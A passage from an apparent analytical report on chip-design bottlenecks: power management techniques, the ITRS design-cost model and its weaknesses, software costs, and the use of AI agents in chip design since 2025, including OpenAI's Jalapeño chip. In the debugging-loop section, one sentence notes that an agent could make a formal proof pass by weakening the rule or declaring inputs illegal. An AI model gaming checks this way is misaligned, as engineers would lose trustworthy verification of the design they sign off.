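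Clock gating reduces α. Storage elements normally receive a clock signal in every cycle, even when their contents do not change. A clock gate blocks the signal until the elements have something new to store. If a unit is busy in one cycle out of ten, gating can eliminate up to 90% of the switching in its clock wiring, but the unit still leaks current. Synthesis tools can insert many clock gates automatically, because the RTL often includes the condition for loading a new value into a register, but a designer has to specify when a larger unit may stop entirely. Engineers must then check that the clock returns before new data arrive, and that the control signal never changes at a moment that would create a false clock pulse.

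Power gating disconnects an idle block from its supply, which stops most of its leakage. It is harder to design because a block without power loses its contents and its outputs drift to meaningless values. The designer has to choose which registers need retention, a small backup supply that preserves their contents, and add isolation cells that hold each output at a safe value. The steps must happen in order: isolate the outputs, save the registers, switch off the power, switch it back on, wait for the voltage to settle, restore the registers and release the outputs. Switching off and on also uses energy. If a block leaks 10 milliwatts and each off-and-on cycle uses 5 microjoules, power gating saves energy only when the block stays idle for more than half a millisecond.

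Designers can divide a chip into voltage domains and run the slower parts at a lower voltage. A block that meets its timing at 0.8 volts uses 36% less switching energy than it would at 1 volt. But a 0.8-volt signal may not fully switch a 1-volt gate, so the design needs level shifters on wires between the domains. Engineers also have to check the timing of these wires for each combination of voltages, which adds to the hundreds of conditions that already complicate timing closure.

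Voltage-frequency scaling changes the voltage and clock speed while the chip runs. If a processor drops to 70% of its original frequency and 80% of its original voltage, its switching power falls to 45% of the original. The same job then takes 43% longer, so the switching energy per job falls only to 64%. The designer must specify which pairs of voltage and frequency are safe, and the controller must raise the voltage before the frequency and lower them in the opposite order. Horowitz and colleagues note that most systems used a few fixed settings so that the manufacturer could test each one before shipping the chip. Early laptops had two settings, one for battery and one for mains power.

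### The 2011 roadmap's estimates

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) estimates how much power each technique saves. The table below lists some of these estimates, with the years in which the roadmap expected the newer techniques to arrive. A factor of 2 means that power halves, and a factor below 1 means that it rises. The figures are a committee's planning estimates, not measurements, and they exclude clock gating.

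| Technique | Switching power | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Cell libraries designed for low power | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Adjusting the voltage beneath transistors | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| Power gating | 0.90 | 10.00 |
| Voltage-frequency scaling | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Several processors at a lower frequency | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Blocks at different frequencies (2013) | 1.26 | 1.00 |
| Supply voltage close to the threshold (2015) | 1.23 | 0.80 |
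| All eight techniques expected from 2011 to 2025 | 4.66 | 0.96 |

Power gating cuts leakage tenfold, but on a busy chip it can save less total power than voltage-frequency scaling. For example, if a chip uses 100 units of switching power and 30 of leakage, power gating cuts the leakage to 3 but raises the switching power to 111, a total saving of 12%. Voltage-frequency scaling cuts switching power by a factor of only 1.5 but saves 26% of the total. Power gating is useful mainly in devices that are idle most of the time, such as phones, where leakage makes up nearly all of the power.

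The factors are also difficult to combine. The roadmap lists ten techniques from before 2011, and multiplying their leakage factors gives a reduction of about 150 times. A real chip is unlikely to achieve this, because the techniques' savings partly overlap. Horowitz and colleagues add that a technique that slows a circuit can increase the power consumption of a fast chip, since the designer has to recover the speed in a way that uses more power.

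For a portable consumer chip, the roadmap projected that the number of logic gates would grow 41-fold between 2011 and 2026. Power would rise from 3.5 to 43.9 watts without further power-saving techniques, or to 8.22 watts if every technique arrived on time. Even the lower figure was more than double the 2011 level, although the roadmap required power to stay flat. Many of the expected savings also depended on system architects and programmers, who could, for example, write software with power consumption in mind.

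### Power-intent files

RTL has no natural way to state that a block can lose power. Designers used to build this behaviour into the RTL itself, which tied each block to one power plan. Now they usually write a separate power-intent file in the Unified Power Format (UPF), IEEE standard 1801. Semiconductor Engineering's *An Inside Look at UPF 4.0* explains that this separation lets engineers write RTL without specifying voltages. A company can then use the same block in a phone chip that switches it off and in a server chip that always keeps it on.

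A UPF file groups parts of the design into power domains. It also defines the supply networks, power switches, isolation, retention and permitted power states, as IEC's *Design and Verification of Low-Power Integrated Circuits* (2015) describes. For a phone's audio block, the file might specify that a certain signal switches the block off, its outputs then stay at 0, and the volume setting is kept. Design software reads the file along with the RTL and inserts the necessary cells.

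This automates much of the implementation, but the file can also contain errors. Suppose an engineer forgets to isolate the wire the audio block uses to interrupt the processor. When the block loses power, the processor may receive a false interrupt. Ordinary RTL simulation won't reveal the fault, because it treats every block as permanently powered. A power-aware simulator reads the UPF file and marks the signals of a switched-off block as unknown, so the error becomes visible if a test switches the block off. Chen therefore argues in *UPF Code Coverage and Corresponding Power Domain Hierarchical Tree for Debugging* that engineers must measure coverage of the UPF file as well as the RTL.

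### The number of power modes

Each domain that can be switched on or off doubles the number of combinations, so ten independent domains have 1,024. The chip can switch any one of the ten domains from each combination, which makes 10,240 single steps, and a fault may be confined to one of them. If each domain can also run at a reduced voltage, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations.

Real domains are rarely independent. If five of the ten work only when a sixth is on, 528 combinations remain, about half the original number. Engineers reduce the number much further by declaring in the UPF file which power states are legal. Siemens' *Low Power Considerations for Verification* recommends this method for limiting the exponential growth. A phone chip might need only a dozen states, such as standby, music and video. The team can then concentrate on these states and the legal transitions between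 them, but it must also show that the power controller never enters an undeclared state.

The new cells also need checking. Siemens' *Bringing reset and power domains together* reports that isolation cells and similar additions can greatly increase the number of reset signals, which return parts of a chip to a known starting state. Resets that arrive at different times can corrupt data passing between domains. *Random Directed Low Power Coverage Methodology*, a conference paper, calls verifying such chips "overwhelmingly complex".

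None of these sources measures how many hours power management adds to verification. Power modes may explain part of the growth in verification staff from 2007 to 2014, soon after voltage scaling ended, but larger designs and embedded processors also added work in those years.

### Physics or automation

Power is usually described as the next bottleneck that automation exposed after timing and verification. Some evidence supports this. Horowitz and colleagues called power the number one problem in chip design in 2005, and the 2011 roadmap called it the industry's major technical problem. As with timing closure, the design flow also relied on a simplification that stopped being true, since designers wrote and simulated RTL on the assumption that every block always had power.

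Without automated design tools, chips would still have reached the same limit on power per square millimetre. Leakage depends on temperature and threshold voltage, and a transistor drawn by hand leaks as much as one placed by software. Automation let teams fill chips with enough logic to reach the limit sooner, and without it many chips would have been smaller and used less power in total. Much of the heat in fast processors also came from raising clock speeds, which was a commercial choice.

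Power is also a property of the finished chip rather than a stage of design, and it adds work to architecture, physical design, verification and software. A tool that did all of this work instantly would shorten the project but would not change the threshold voltage. Power therefore fits the fourth mechanism, in which an outside change creates the limit, and is poor evidence that automating one stage makes another stage the limit.

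The industry had reached a power limit before, in the 1980s, when the last large NMOS chips exceeded 10 watts and Intel had not yet synthesized a processor's control logic. Switching to CMOS cut the power of a comparable processor about tenfold, so the change in manufacturing process solved most of the problem. When voltage scaling ended, no similar replacement for CMOS was ready.

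## Embedded software and the industry's design-cost model

Many of the power savings on a modern chip depend on software that controls when blocks are switched off, and nearly everything else an SoC does depends on software too. In the usual account, writing this software became the next bottleneck. The best-known evidence is a cost model published from 2001 to 2013 by the committee behind the chip industry's roadmap. In it, software cost more than hardware from 2007 to 2010, and then suddenly much less.

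### Software that ships with the chip

When a phone chip powers up, its processor fetches its first instructions from a small permanent memory. These instructions, called firmware, start the clocks, set up the external memory and load an operating system such as Android. The operating system needs a driver for each block of the chip. A driver turns a general request, such as playing a sound at half volume, into the reads and writes that the block responds to.

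An SoC can't play sound without an audio driver, even if its audio block works perfectly. The phone maker can't easily write the driver, because only the chip company knows the block in enough detail. Firmware also contributes to respins, according to Siemens' 2026 survey.

Programmers could always write some of this code before the chip existed, but they had little to run it on. Suppose starting the operating system takes 10 billion clock cycles. The speeds below are round assumptions.

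| Platform | Available once | Cycles per second (assumed) | Time to start the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL simulation | The RTL is written | 1,000 | 116 days |
| Emulator | The RTL is written | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| Virtual prototype | The architects' plan is fixed | 100 million | 100 seconds |
| Finished chip | Chips return from the factory | 1 billion | 10 seconds |

With only RTL simulation available, most testing of the software had to wait for the first chips.

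### Virtual prototypes and emulators

A virtual prototype is a program that imitates the chip on an ordinary computer. Programmers compile their code for the chip's processor, and the prototype carries out an equivalent operation for each instruction. Suppose an instruction sets the volume by writing the number 5 to an address in the audio block. RTL simulation would work out every signal on the connecting wires over several clock cycles, while the prototype makes a single function call that passes the address and the 5 to a simple model of the block. This shortcut, called transaction-level modelling, accounts for much of the prototype's speed advantage over RTL simulation.

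However, the prototype lacks exact timing, so a driver that reads a result too early may work on the prototype and fail on the chip. The prototype can also differ from the RTL, since different people write the two from the same specification. Many teams therefore move their software to an emulator, which runs the actual design, once the RTL is ready.

Electronic Design's *Virtualization Innovations Drive Cost Optimization* describes how several companies began selling virtual prototypes around the end of the 1990s, each with its own way of writing models. By 2006 they had run out of customers willing to accept models that worked with only one supplier's tools. Synopsys then donated some of its technology to a standards group, which produced a common interface called TLM-2.0.

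Suppose hardware design takes 60 weeks, manufacturing 12 and software 40. If the programmers wait for the chip, the project takes 112 weeks. If they get a virtual prototype in week 15, they finish in week 55 and need perhaps four more weeks to adapt the software when the chips arrive in week 72, so the project takes 76 weeks. This saves 36 weeks, but the programmers work for 44 weeks instead of 40, and someone has to build the prototype.

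Emulator users also mostly report savings in time. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* summarizes talks at a conference for customers of Cadence, which sells emulators. Jerry Cao, a software director, had basic Android running 30 minutes after the chips arrived and gave customers a full demonstration after three days. He said this was five times as fast as without such equipment, which would mean the demonstration would otherwise have taken about 15 days. Joshua Kiepert of the chip company Marvell said his team could develop firmware months sooner than with its earlier FPGA-only prototypes.

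Hardware delays are expensive because they hold up many programmers. Electronic Design cites an estimate by the market research firm IBS that a three-month hardware delay directly costs $12.5 million when 200 engineers are writing software. That is $250,000 per engineer per year, so the estimate assumes that all 200 can do no useful work during the delay. A team that could run its software on a virtual prototype in the meantime would lose less.

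### Gates per designer-year

The roadmap committee built its model to address the "design productivity gap", in which the number of transistors that fit on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them well. If companies could not fill larger chips, they would have less reason to pay for the factories that made them. Kahng, Lee and Li describe the model in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* as an effort to measure progress in design technology by how well it controls costs.

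The formula for hardware is simple:

hardware cost = (gates ÷ gates per designer-year) × yearly cost of a designer and tools

In 1990, a designer cost $181,568 a year including overheads, and the software tools for one designer cost $99,301. The committee normally raised the designer cost by 5% a year and the tool cost by 3.9%, with smaller increases after 2002. The market research firm Gartner/Dataquest supplied the productivity figures. The table shows those from the 2011 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). That edition also has a separate series for software, which is oddly expressed in gates.

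| Year | Innovation | Hardware gain | Hardware gates per designer-year | Software series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Design in RTL (starting point) | | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Place and route by the design team itself | 38.9% | 5,550 | |
| 1995 | Engineers who take a block from RTL to layout | 63.6% | 9,090 | |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks (under 75,000 gates) | 340% | 40,000 | |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks (up to 1 million gates) | 38.9% | 56,000 | |
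| 2001 | Integrated physical-design suites | 63.6% | 91,000 | 87,000 |
| 2003 | Integrated verification tools | 37.5% | 125,000 | 87,000 |
| 2005 | Transaction-level modelling | 60% | 200,000 | 250,000 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks (over 1 million gates) | 200% | 600,000 | 323,000 |
| 2009 | Many identical processor cores | 100% | 1,200,000 | 646,000 |
| 2011 | Virtual prototypes for software | none | 1,200,000 | 2,584,000 |

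Logic synthesis is missing because the series starts in 1990, the year to which the committee dated the RTL method.

The largest gain, 340%, came from reusing small blocks. A team that licenses a memory controller, or copies one from its last chip, counts the controller's gates as output without having designed them. If reusing gates took no effort, a 340% gain would mean that 77% of the gates on a chip were reused. Connecting and checking them takes effort, so the share would have to be higher. The formula also omits licence fees, so it makes reuse look cheaper than it is.

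In the model, hardware productivity rises 300-fold between 1990 and 2011. The three reuse steps multiply it by about 18. Place and route, the physical-design suites, the verification tools and transaction-level modelling together multiply it by 5. Engineers with broader skills add a factor of 1.6, and identical cores add a factor of 2. The model therefore implies that companies eased the limit on hardware design mainly by reusing existing designs for most of the chip, and secondarily by automating design stages.

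Gate count also overstates designers' output. Copying a processor core eight times adds millions of gates with little design work, but the chip is useful only if someone writes software that keeps all eight cores busy. The ITRS mentions a rule of thumb from consumer electronics that a product's transistor count grows exponentially while its usefulness grows linearly.

### The $7.7 billion chip

The 2011 example is a chip for a portable consumer device with 48.9 million logic gates. Designing it takes about 41 designer-years at 1.2 million gates per designer-year. The committee put the hardware cost at $25.7 million, or about $630,000 per designer-year. At the 1990 productivity of 4,000 gates per designer-year, the same chip would take about 12,200 designer-years and cost $7.7 billion.

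The two costs differ by a factor of 300 because the two productivity figures differ by that factor. The calculation uses no other evidence of what design technology saved, and it assumes the company would have designed the same chip either way.

Nobody would have spent $7.7 billion to design the chip at 1990 productivity. Finishing it in a year would have taken more than 12,000 designers, while about a hundred people designed Intel's 486. At that productivity, the actual budget of $25.7 million would have covered a chip of about 163,000 gates. The benefit of the innovations is the difference in value between the large chip and whatever people would have built without them. If no customer would have paid $7.7 billion for the design, this benefit must be less than that figure suggests.

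The committee recognized part of this problem in *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), which concluded that without further innovation, either costs would become prohibitive or designs would have "less valuable content". A chart in its chapter on example chips showed how the mix of new logic, reused logic and memory would change if productivity grew by only 42% per manufacturing generation.

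The tool industry uses the number more loosely. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Frank Schirrmeister, then at Cadence, writes that the chip would have cost $7.7 billion without advances in EDA, instead of about $40 million. But only the $40 million includes software. The list of innovations also includes block reuse, broadly skilled engineers and identical cores, which are not EDA tools. Removing only the four tool and modelling steps would raise the hardware cost fivefold, to about $130 million. This division is rough, since designers need good tools to reuse large blocks.

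### The years when software cost more than hardware

The committee changed its example chip from one for a handheld organizer in 2001 to one for a portable consumer device by 2007. The last column of the table below shows the hardware cost without the innovations, as printed in each edition.

| Edition | Logic gates (millions) | Hardware ($ millions) | Software ($ millions) | Software's share | Hardware without innovations ($ millions) |
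|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.0 | 15.1 | not counted | | 342 |
| 2003 | 4.9 | 20.1 | not counted | | 630 |
| 2005 | 6.5 | almost 20 | not counted | | 900 |
| 2007 | 17.0 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 61% | 900 |
| 2009 | 31.6 | 15.7 | 29.6 | 65% | 1,800 |
| 2011 | 48.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 35% | 7,708 |

The 2007 edition reported that software cost exceeded hardware cost "for the first time in the history of SOC design". It was the first edition in the table to include a software figure, so the earlier figures don't show when software cost overtook hardware cost.

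The productivity series suggest that software overtook hardware in the model mainly because hardware became cheaper to design. Between 2005 and 2007, the reuse of very large blocks tripled hardware productivity, while software productivity rose by only 29%. Without that tripling, the hardware of the 2007 chip would have cost $46.5 million, nearly twice as much as its software. This is the first mechanism from the opening section, in which one stage's share grows because others shrink.

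The fall in 2011 came instead from a new assumption about software productivity. The 2009 edition had projected software costs of $56.4 million for 2011, but two years later the committee put the figure at $14.1 million, exactly a quarter of that. It had added virtual prototypes to its list and assumed that they raised software productivity by 300%, to four times the output per programmer. Without this assumption, software would have made up 69% of the cost in 2011 instead of 35%.

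A gain this large and sudden is hard to believe. Virtual prototypes had been on sale for about a decade, so companies must have adopted them gradually. Their main benefit is that programmers can start earlier, which shortens the schedule but does not reduce the hours they work. Prototypes do save some effort, since a programmer can stop the whole simulated system and inspect any part of it, but the roadmap contains no evidence that they save three-quarters of it. Software therefore probably remained the larger cost in 2011, if the rest of the model was right.

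### Estimates and missed forecasts

The gains in the productivity table look precise, but their decimals most likely come from dividing round numbers rather than from measurement. Converted into designers per million gates, the figures from 1990 to 2005 are 250, 180, 110, 25, 18, 11, 8 and 5. The drop from 250 to 180 is a productivity gain of 38.9%, and so is the drop from 25 to 18.

In the same period, a Japanese working group estimated 1999 productivity at 360,000 gates per designer-year for new logic and 720,000 for reused logic, about 6 and 12 times Gartner/Dataquest's figure. A footnote in the 2003 edition attributes the difference to market segments, the amount of custom circuitry and design methods. The committee argued that the Japanese figures would make the savings even larger, but this is true only if productivity in 1990 was still 4,000 gates. If Japanese designers were already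 six times as productive in 1990, the savings ratio would stay the same and the $7.7 billion would fall to about $1.3 billion.

The committee carried some numbers from one edition to the next without recalculating them. The cost without innovations was $900 million in both the 2005 and 2007 editions, although the chip had grown from 6.5 to 17 million gates. By the committee's own formula, the 2007 figure should have been about $2.3 billion. All four editions from 2003 to 2009 put productivity growth since 1990 at 39.6% a year, while their tables imply between 30% and 35%. The jump from $1.8 billion to $7.7 billion between 2009 and 2011 is therefore partly a correction, but the committee had also added the doubling from identical cores to the innovations it removed.

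The forecasts were less accurate. In 2001, the committee expected an "intelligent testbench" to arrive in 2003 and raise productivity by 37.5%. This program would divide a design into verifiable blocks, run the right verification tools on each and report coverage. The 2005 edition of the ITRS kept the 2003 gain but renamed the innovation a verification tool suite. It also listed an intelligent testbench for 2011, with a further gain of 37.5%. The 2011 edition moved that date to 2012. This delay explains most of the rise in the hardware cost projected for 2011, from $19.4 million in the 2009 edition to $25.7 million in the 2011 edition.

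Software forecasts slipped too. In 2009 the committee expected a compiler for chips with many processors to raise software productivity by 200% in 2013. In the 2011 edition, it expected tools with nearly the same description in 2019, with a gain of 60%. It also assumed that identical cores had doubled software productivity in 2009, yet it listed the design of concurrent software, which runs on several cores at once, among the industry's long-term "Grand Challenges".

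The model's builders knew they lacked data. In *Design Cost Modeling and Data Collection Infrastructure*, Kahng argued that evaluating design cost in practice required standard ways to measure it, and described software that recorded data from design tools as they ran. In 2016, Kahng and colleagues still did not think anyone knew how to measure what design tools contributed to finished products.

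They did measure something narrower, by running three small designs through four versions of a leading place-and-route program released between 2010 and 2015. On a 45-nanometre process, the oldest version's layouts used on average 13% more wire and 9% more power than the newest version's. On a newer 28-nanometre process, two of the older versions could not complete one of the designs. Part of the progress in tools thus went into keeping up with harder manufacturing processes. The tests measured layout quality, not designers' hours, so they cannot confirm or refute the model's percentages.

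### Software's share of the cost

The 2011 edition contains two figures for software that seem to conflict. Software makes up 35% of the cost of the example chip in the model, but according to the introduction to the same chapter, it can account for 80% or more of the cost of developing embedded systems.

The model includes only what the committee calls hardware-related software, such as the code a chip needs to run at all. The 80% figure covers whole products, including applications that other companies may write. If the $25.7 million were the only hardware cost in such a product and software made up 80% of the total, software would cost about $103 million, about seven times the $14.1 million in the model.

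The 80% figure is also poor evidence of a trend. The committee used it in 2001, when its model did not count software, and repeated it in 2007, 2009 and 2011, each time as true "now". If the figure was accurate throughout, software's share of product cost did not change in ten years.

Other estimates also vary in scope. Design & Reuse's *SoC Silicon and Software Design Cost Analysis* (2013), which announces a study by the market research firm Semico, states that software had become the largest part of the effort to create an SoC and that the cost of integrating licensed blocks was rising. According to Kahng and colleagues, the last version of the ITRS model put the total design cost of a portable consumer chip at $45.4 million in 2013, and at $3.4 billion in 2028 if innovation stopped.

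Palma and colleagues report a design cost of $542 million for an advanced chip of 2020. That is 12 times the ITRS total for 2013, largely because it covers a more ambitious chip and more kinds of work. Electronic Design reports that the analyst Gary Smith used ITRS data to warn that design costs would reach half a billion dollars by the mid-2010s. None of these totals shows how software's share has changed since 2013, and the Semico and ITRS estimates predate the boom in AI accelerators.

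### Cheaper hardware or more software

Software's share of a project can grow because hardware design gets faster or because the software itself grows. The ITRS contains evidence for both. In its cost model, block reuse made hardware cheaper, which left software as the larger cost. But a chart the committee introduced in 2007 shows demand for software doubling every 10 months, while the productivity of programmers writing hardware-dependent software doubles only every five years.

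At those rates, demand would grow 64-fold in five years and productivity twofold, so companies would need 32 times as many programmers. No industry can hire that fast, so the demand curve describes the software companies wanted rather than what they produced. The chart is also inconsistent with the cost model, in which software productivity rose more than sevenfold between 2001 and 2009, doubling about every 2.8 years. Neither series reliably measures how much software work grew.

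Some of the growth had little to do with design tools. Phone buyers wanted cameras, games and web browsers, so the chip needed drivers and an operating system that supported these features. The power limit also led designers to use several slower cores, which added work for programmers. Both changes belong to the fourth mechanism, because they would have increased the software work even if engineers had still designed the hardware by hand.

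Hardware would nevertheless have remained the larger cost on any chip of this size if it had been designed by hand. So software is a better precedent than power for the idea that speeding up one stage makes another limiting. But in the model, reusing finished blocks shifted the balance from hardware to software, and reuse can reduce the work in a stage only when the next project needs something that an earlier one already produced.

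## AI agents in chip design since 2025

A large language model can write RTL for a block that nobody has designed before, which a library of finished blocks cannot provide. Since 2025, chip companies have used these models as agents that run design software, read the output and choose the next step. If this makes RTL quick to produce, another stage should limit the project, unless agents speed up that stage too.

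### What the agents do

Agents write and rewrite RTL, generate tests, debug failed simulations and tune the settings of physical-design tools. Alex Starr, who leads applied AI at AMD, uses debugging as the main example in AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026). Testing a design can involve millions of simulations and produce thousands of issues, which engineers used to sort largely by hand. Agents now help group similar failures and decide which to work on first.

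In Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, describes a similar approach. His team runs hundreds of agents overnight to work on verification, timing closure and reducing area. The agents read the logs, look for the cause of a problem, and change parameters before trying again.

Tool vendors describe more independent agents. Synopsys presented "fully autonomous" workflows at a 2026 industry conference, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys advances agentic AI chip design with AMD and Microsoft* (2026). A Synopsys executive says in SiliconANGLE's *Chip design complexity drives Synopsys* (2026) that agents reduce the time to tape-out, but gives no figures. *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) compares products from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens and finds that their agents all remain subordinate to older tools.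 The model that OpenAI and Synopsys are building together will also operate existing EDA software, according to *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* (Uko, 2026).

### A debugging loop, step by step

Suppose a chip sometimes loses a message from a queue. After a night of random tests, the simulator reports 300 failures. An agent reads the logs, finds that 280 of them involve the same queue, and treats these as one fault. It then reruns the shortest failing test with the same inputs and records every signal around the queue.

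The agent works backwards through the recording and finds a clock cycle in which a cancellation and a power-down request both discarded the newest message. The queue's counter fell by two, although only one message had been removed, so the queue later accepted a message it had no room for and overwrote an older one. The agent changes the RTL to ignore cancellations during a power-down request when the queue is full, and the failing test then passes in simulation.

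The agent then runs a formal checker on the rule that the counter always equals the number of stored messages. The checker finds a sequence of inputs that breaks the rule when the queue is half full. The agent extends the repair to cover every fill level, and the proof succeeds. But the repair has added a gate with a delay of 30 picoseconds to a path with 10 picoseconds of slack, so the timing analyser reports a slack of −20 picoseconds. The agent rearranges the logic and runs all the checks again. When they pass, an engineer reviews the change.

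The conventional tools determine whether a repair passes because they calculate the result from the design. A language model can produce a wrong repair with a convincing explanation. Synopsys' *Using AI to Debug More Quickly and Accurately* (2026) lists agents' hallucinations among the causes of failed tests, and Starr writes that AI workflows must operate within strict validation and verification.

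However, an agent could make the proof succeed by weakening the rule or declaring the troublesome inputs illegal, so engineers need to control changes to the rules as well as the RTL. They also have to decide whether the chip should ignore the cancellation.

### AI use in the 2026 survey

Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports a 2026 survey of 604 verification professionals. Of these, 82.8% said they used AI beyond evaluation or pilot projects, but only 9.0% called it broadly integrated across the verification flow.

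The most common uses were debugging, generating tests and testbenches, and modelling and analysing coverage. The benefits participants reported most often were better productivity and faster debugging. Their main obstacles, which did not include cost, were connecting AI to existing tools, getting enough good data, and trusting or explaining the results.

The survey's definition of AI includes older machine-learning and optimization methods, so the 82.8% is not the share of teams that use agents. It would include, for example, a team that has spent ten years using a statistical program to choose its tests.

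Only 5% of chip projects in the same survey succeeded with their first silicon, but this doesn't show that AI caused failures or failed to prevent them. Participants described the AI they use now, while chips that have already come back from the factory were verified months earlier. The success rate was already falling by 2022, before agents were in use. Teams with the hardest chips may also have been the first to adopt AI, which would make AI look harmful even if it helped.

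Comparing AI users with non-users would not settle the question either. If 17% of the 320 chip participants did not use AI, a 5% success rate among those roughly 55 people would mean about three successes. A difference of one or two successes could easily be due to chance.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is designed for inference, which means running trained AI models to answer users. OpenAI (2026) said it took the chip from initial design to tape-out in nine months. It credited close cooperation between its hardware and software engineers, Broadcom's experience in turning designs into silicon, and AI models that sped up parts of the work.

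The nine months start with the first RTL, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a talk by OpenAI's engineers. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) gives about 16 months, counting from when OpenAI began hiring the team. The table combines the two accounts with OpenAI's plans.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Hiring begins |
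| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 (calculated) | First RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| August 2026 | First detailed results; a second version is in manufacture |
| End of 2026 | Planned start of deployment |
| 2027 | Production increases, mostly late in the year |

The time from hiring to first deployment is about 30 months. If agents had eliminated the nine months between first RTL and tape-out, the whole project would have been only 1.4 times as fast.

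The best-documented work by AI was on the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that engineers had already optimized these components before the models searched for further improvements (*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, 2026). The search saved area and took weeks off the schedule. One redesigned multiplier used about 15% less area and needed one clock cycle instead of two, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI开始优化自己的“大脑”*, 2026). OpenAI estimates that the models' changes reduced the cell area of the chip's vector unit by 13% and of its matrix unit by 10%. Shan and colleagues give 8% for the vector unit, perhaps because they use a different measure of area.

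Arithmetic circuits suit both agents and formal proof because a checker can compare each new design with a simple reference. An agent can therefore try hundreds of versions of a multiplier with little extra work for people. Saving a clock cycle makes the comparison harder, because the storage elements in the two designs no longer match and the checker has to compare behaviour across cycles.

People still did the core design of the Jalapeño chip. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) attributes that design to OpenAI, with Broadcom contributing specific knowledge. Broadcom also worked on the silicon implementation, and the manufacturer Celestica worked on boards and racks.

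OpenAI's engineers began without a complete specification. They simulated workloads, changed the RTL, measured its speed and area, and revised their plans. ServeTheHome reports that they made major changes up to the day they froze the RTL. Faster design may therefore have let them finish sooner and also postpone decisions about what to build.

Deployment of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip was due to start about 13 months after tape-out, longer than the nine months from first RTL to tape-out. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) still listed production qualification and software among the remaining work. Agents helped with the software, and in less than two months the team got three AI models outside its original plan running at high speed. For selected parts of one of these models, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times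 as fast as code by human experts.

Agents could do little about manufacturing. Shan and colleagues report that the second version of Jalapeño should deliver about 25% more performance per watt. If that version goes into production instead of the first, the chip will not count as a first-silicon success, even though the first chips worked. Futurum adds that competition for advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory, could affect deployment more than design did.

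### AMD's graphics processors

OpenAI then applied the same approach to AMD chips. Its models rewrote the RTL of important blocks in AMD's upcoming flagship graphics processor (GPU) (see also Ferreira, 2026, *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*). The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI considers this equal to about a year of normal progress, achieved in less than five months. Blocks in AMD's next flagship CPU improved by less than 10%.

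AMD's engineers had already optimized these GPU blocks heavily, so the models started from good designs. The comparison of five months with a year applies only to improving the blocks, not to designing a whole GPU. AMD put some of the changes into a chip it had recently sent for manufacture and saved others for later versions. This suggests that the agents improved the chip but didn't get it to manufacture sooner, because other work largely determined that date.

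AMD also continued to rely on conventional verification. It verified its MI455X GPU with simulation, formal checking and emulation models of up to 20 billion gates, according to Synopsys (2026), which supplied the tools. Engineers ran long software workloads on the emulators and reported performance problems to the designers before the chip existed.

### The limiting stage when RTL is cheap

The evidence still best supports verification as the limiting stage, but verification was already the largest stage before agents arrived. It took 49% of project time in the 2026 survey. By the 2020 staffing figures, design work took only about a quarter of the combined time of designers and verification engineers. If agents did all of that design work without taking any of the engineers' time, the engineers would be about 1.33 times as productive, and all their remaining work would be verification.

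Vendors make a claim similar to the Siemens survey's, but stronger than its results support. Undo's *How AMD reduces schedule risk by cutting debug time* puts verification at close to 70% of project time and calls debugging the biggest drain on that time. Undo sells debugging software, and 70% is the familiar figure that Siemens tried to keep out of its survey answers.

However, agents may reduce verification work as much as design work. Unlike logic synthesis, they work directly on debugging and writing tests. Together with running simulations, these tasks took up 65% of verification engineers' time in 2020. If agents halved the time spent on all three, and designers divide their verification time in the same way, the two groups would save about 24% of their combined time, almost as much as from eliminating design time. The survey's reports of faster debugging support this possibility but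 don't measure the saving.

Some of the time saved will probably go into more checking. Semiconductor Engineering notes that code written by AI still fails tests and needs debugging, and teams have more versions to test when RTL is easy to generate. Starr's article for AMD also presents faster debugging as a way to resolve more of the issues found in each cycle. Verification could then take as long as before while the chips improve, and a survey of project time would show no change.

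Specification is a plausible next limit, because agents that write both RTL and tests from a faulty specification will repeat its mistakes in both. In OpenAI's account of Jalapeño, engineers spent the design period working out what they wanted. OpenAI's models have also designed a processor core from a specification, but the specification was for RISC-V, an open standard with detailed public documents that most new blocks lack. These are examples rather than measurements, and neither shows that specification took longer than verification.

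The evidence for sign-off, the final decision that a design is ready to manufacture, is weaker still. The survey's participants have trouble trusting AI results, which could slow sign-off, but that doesn't show how long sign-off takes. The integration obstacle in the survey is connecting AI to design tools, not connecting the blocks of a chip. Jalapeño provides better evidence about chip integration, because much of the work after tape-out was getting the chip, its software and the surrounding system to work together. By calendar time, that work and manufacturing limited the project more than writing RTL did.

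According to Starr, companies often have enough computing power and tools, but their engineers don't yet know how to reorganize their work around agents. This bottleneck limits how quickly agents spread through every stage of chip design, including verification.

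## Automated research inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents in their own research, and the agents handle some stages much better than others. Intel's engineers left no figures for how much labour logic synthesis saved them. OpenAI and Anthropic have published many figures about their agents, but each company took its own measurements and chose which to release.

### Six stages of AI research

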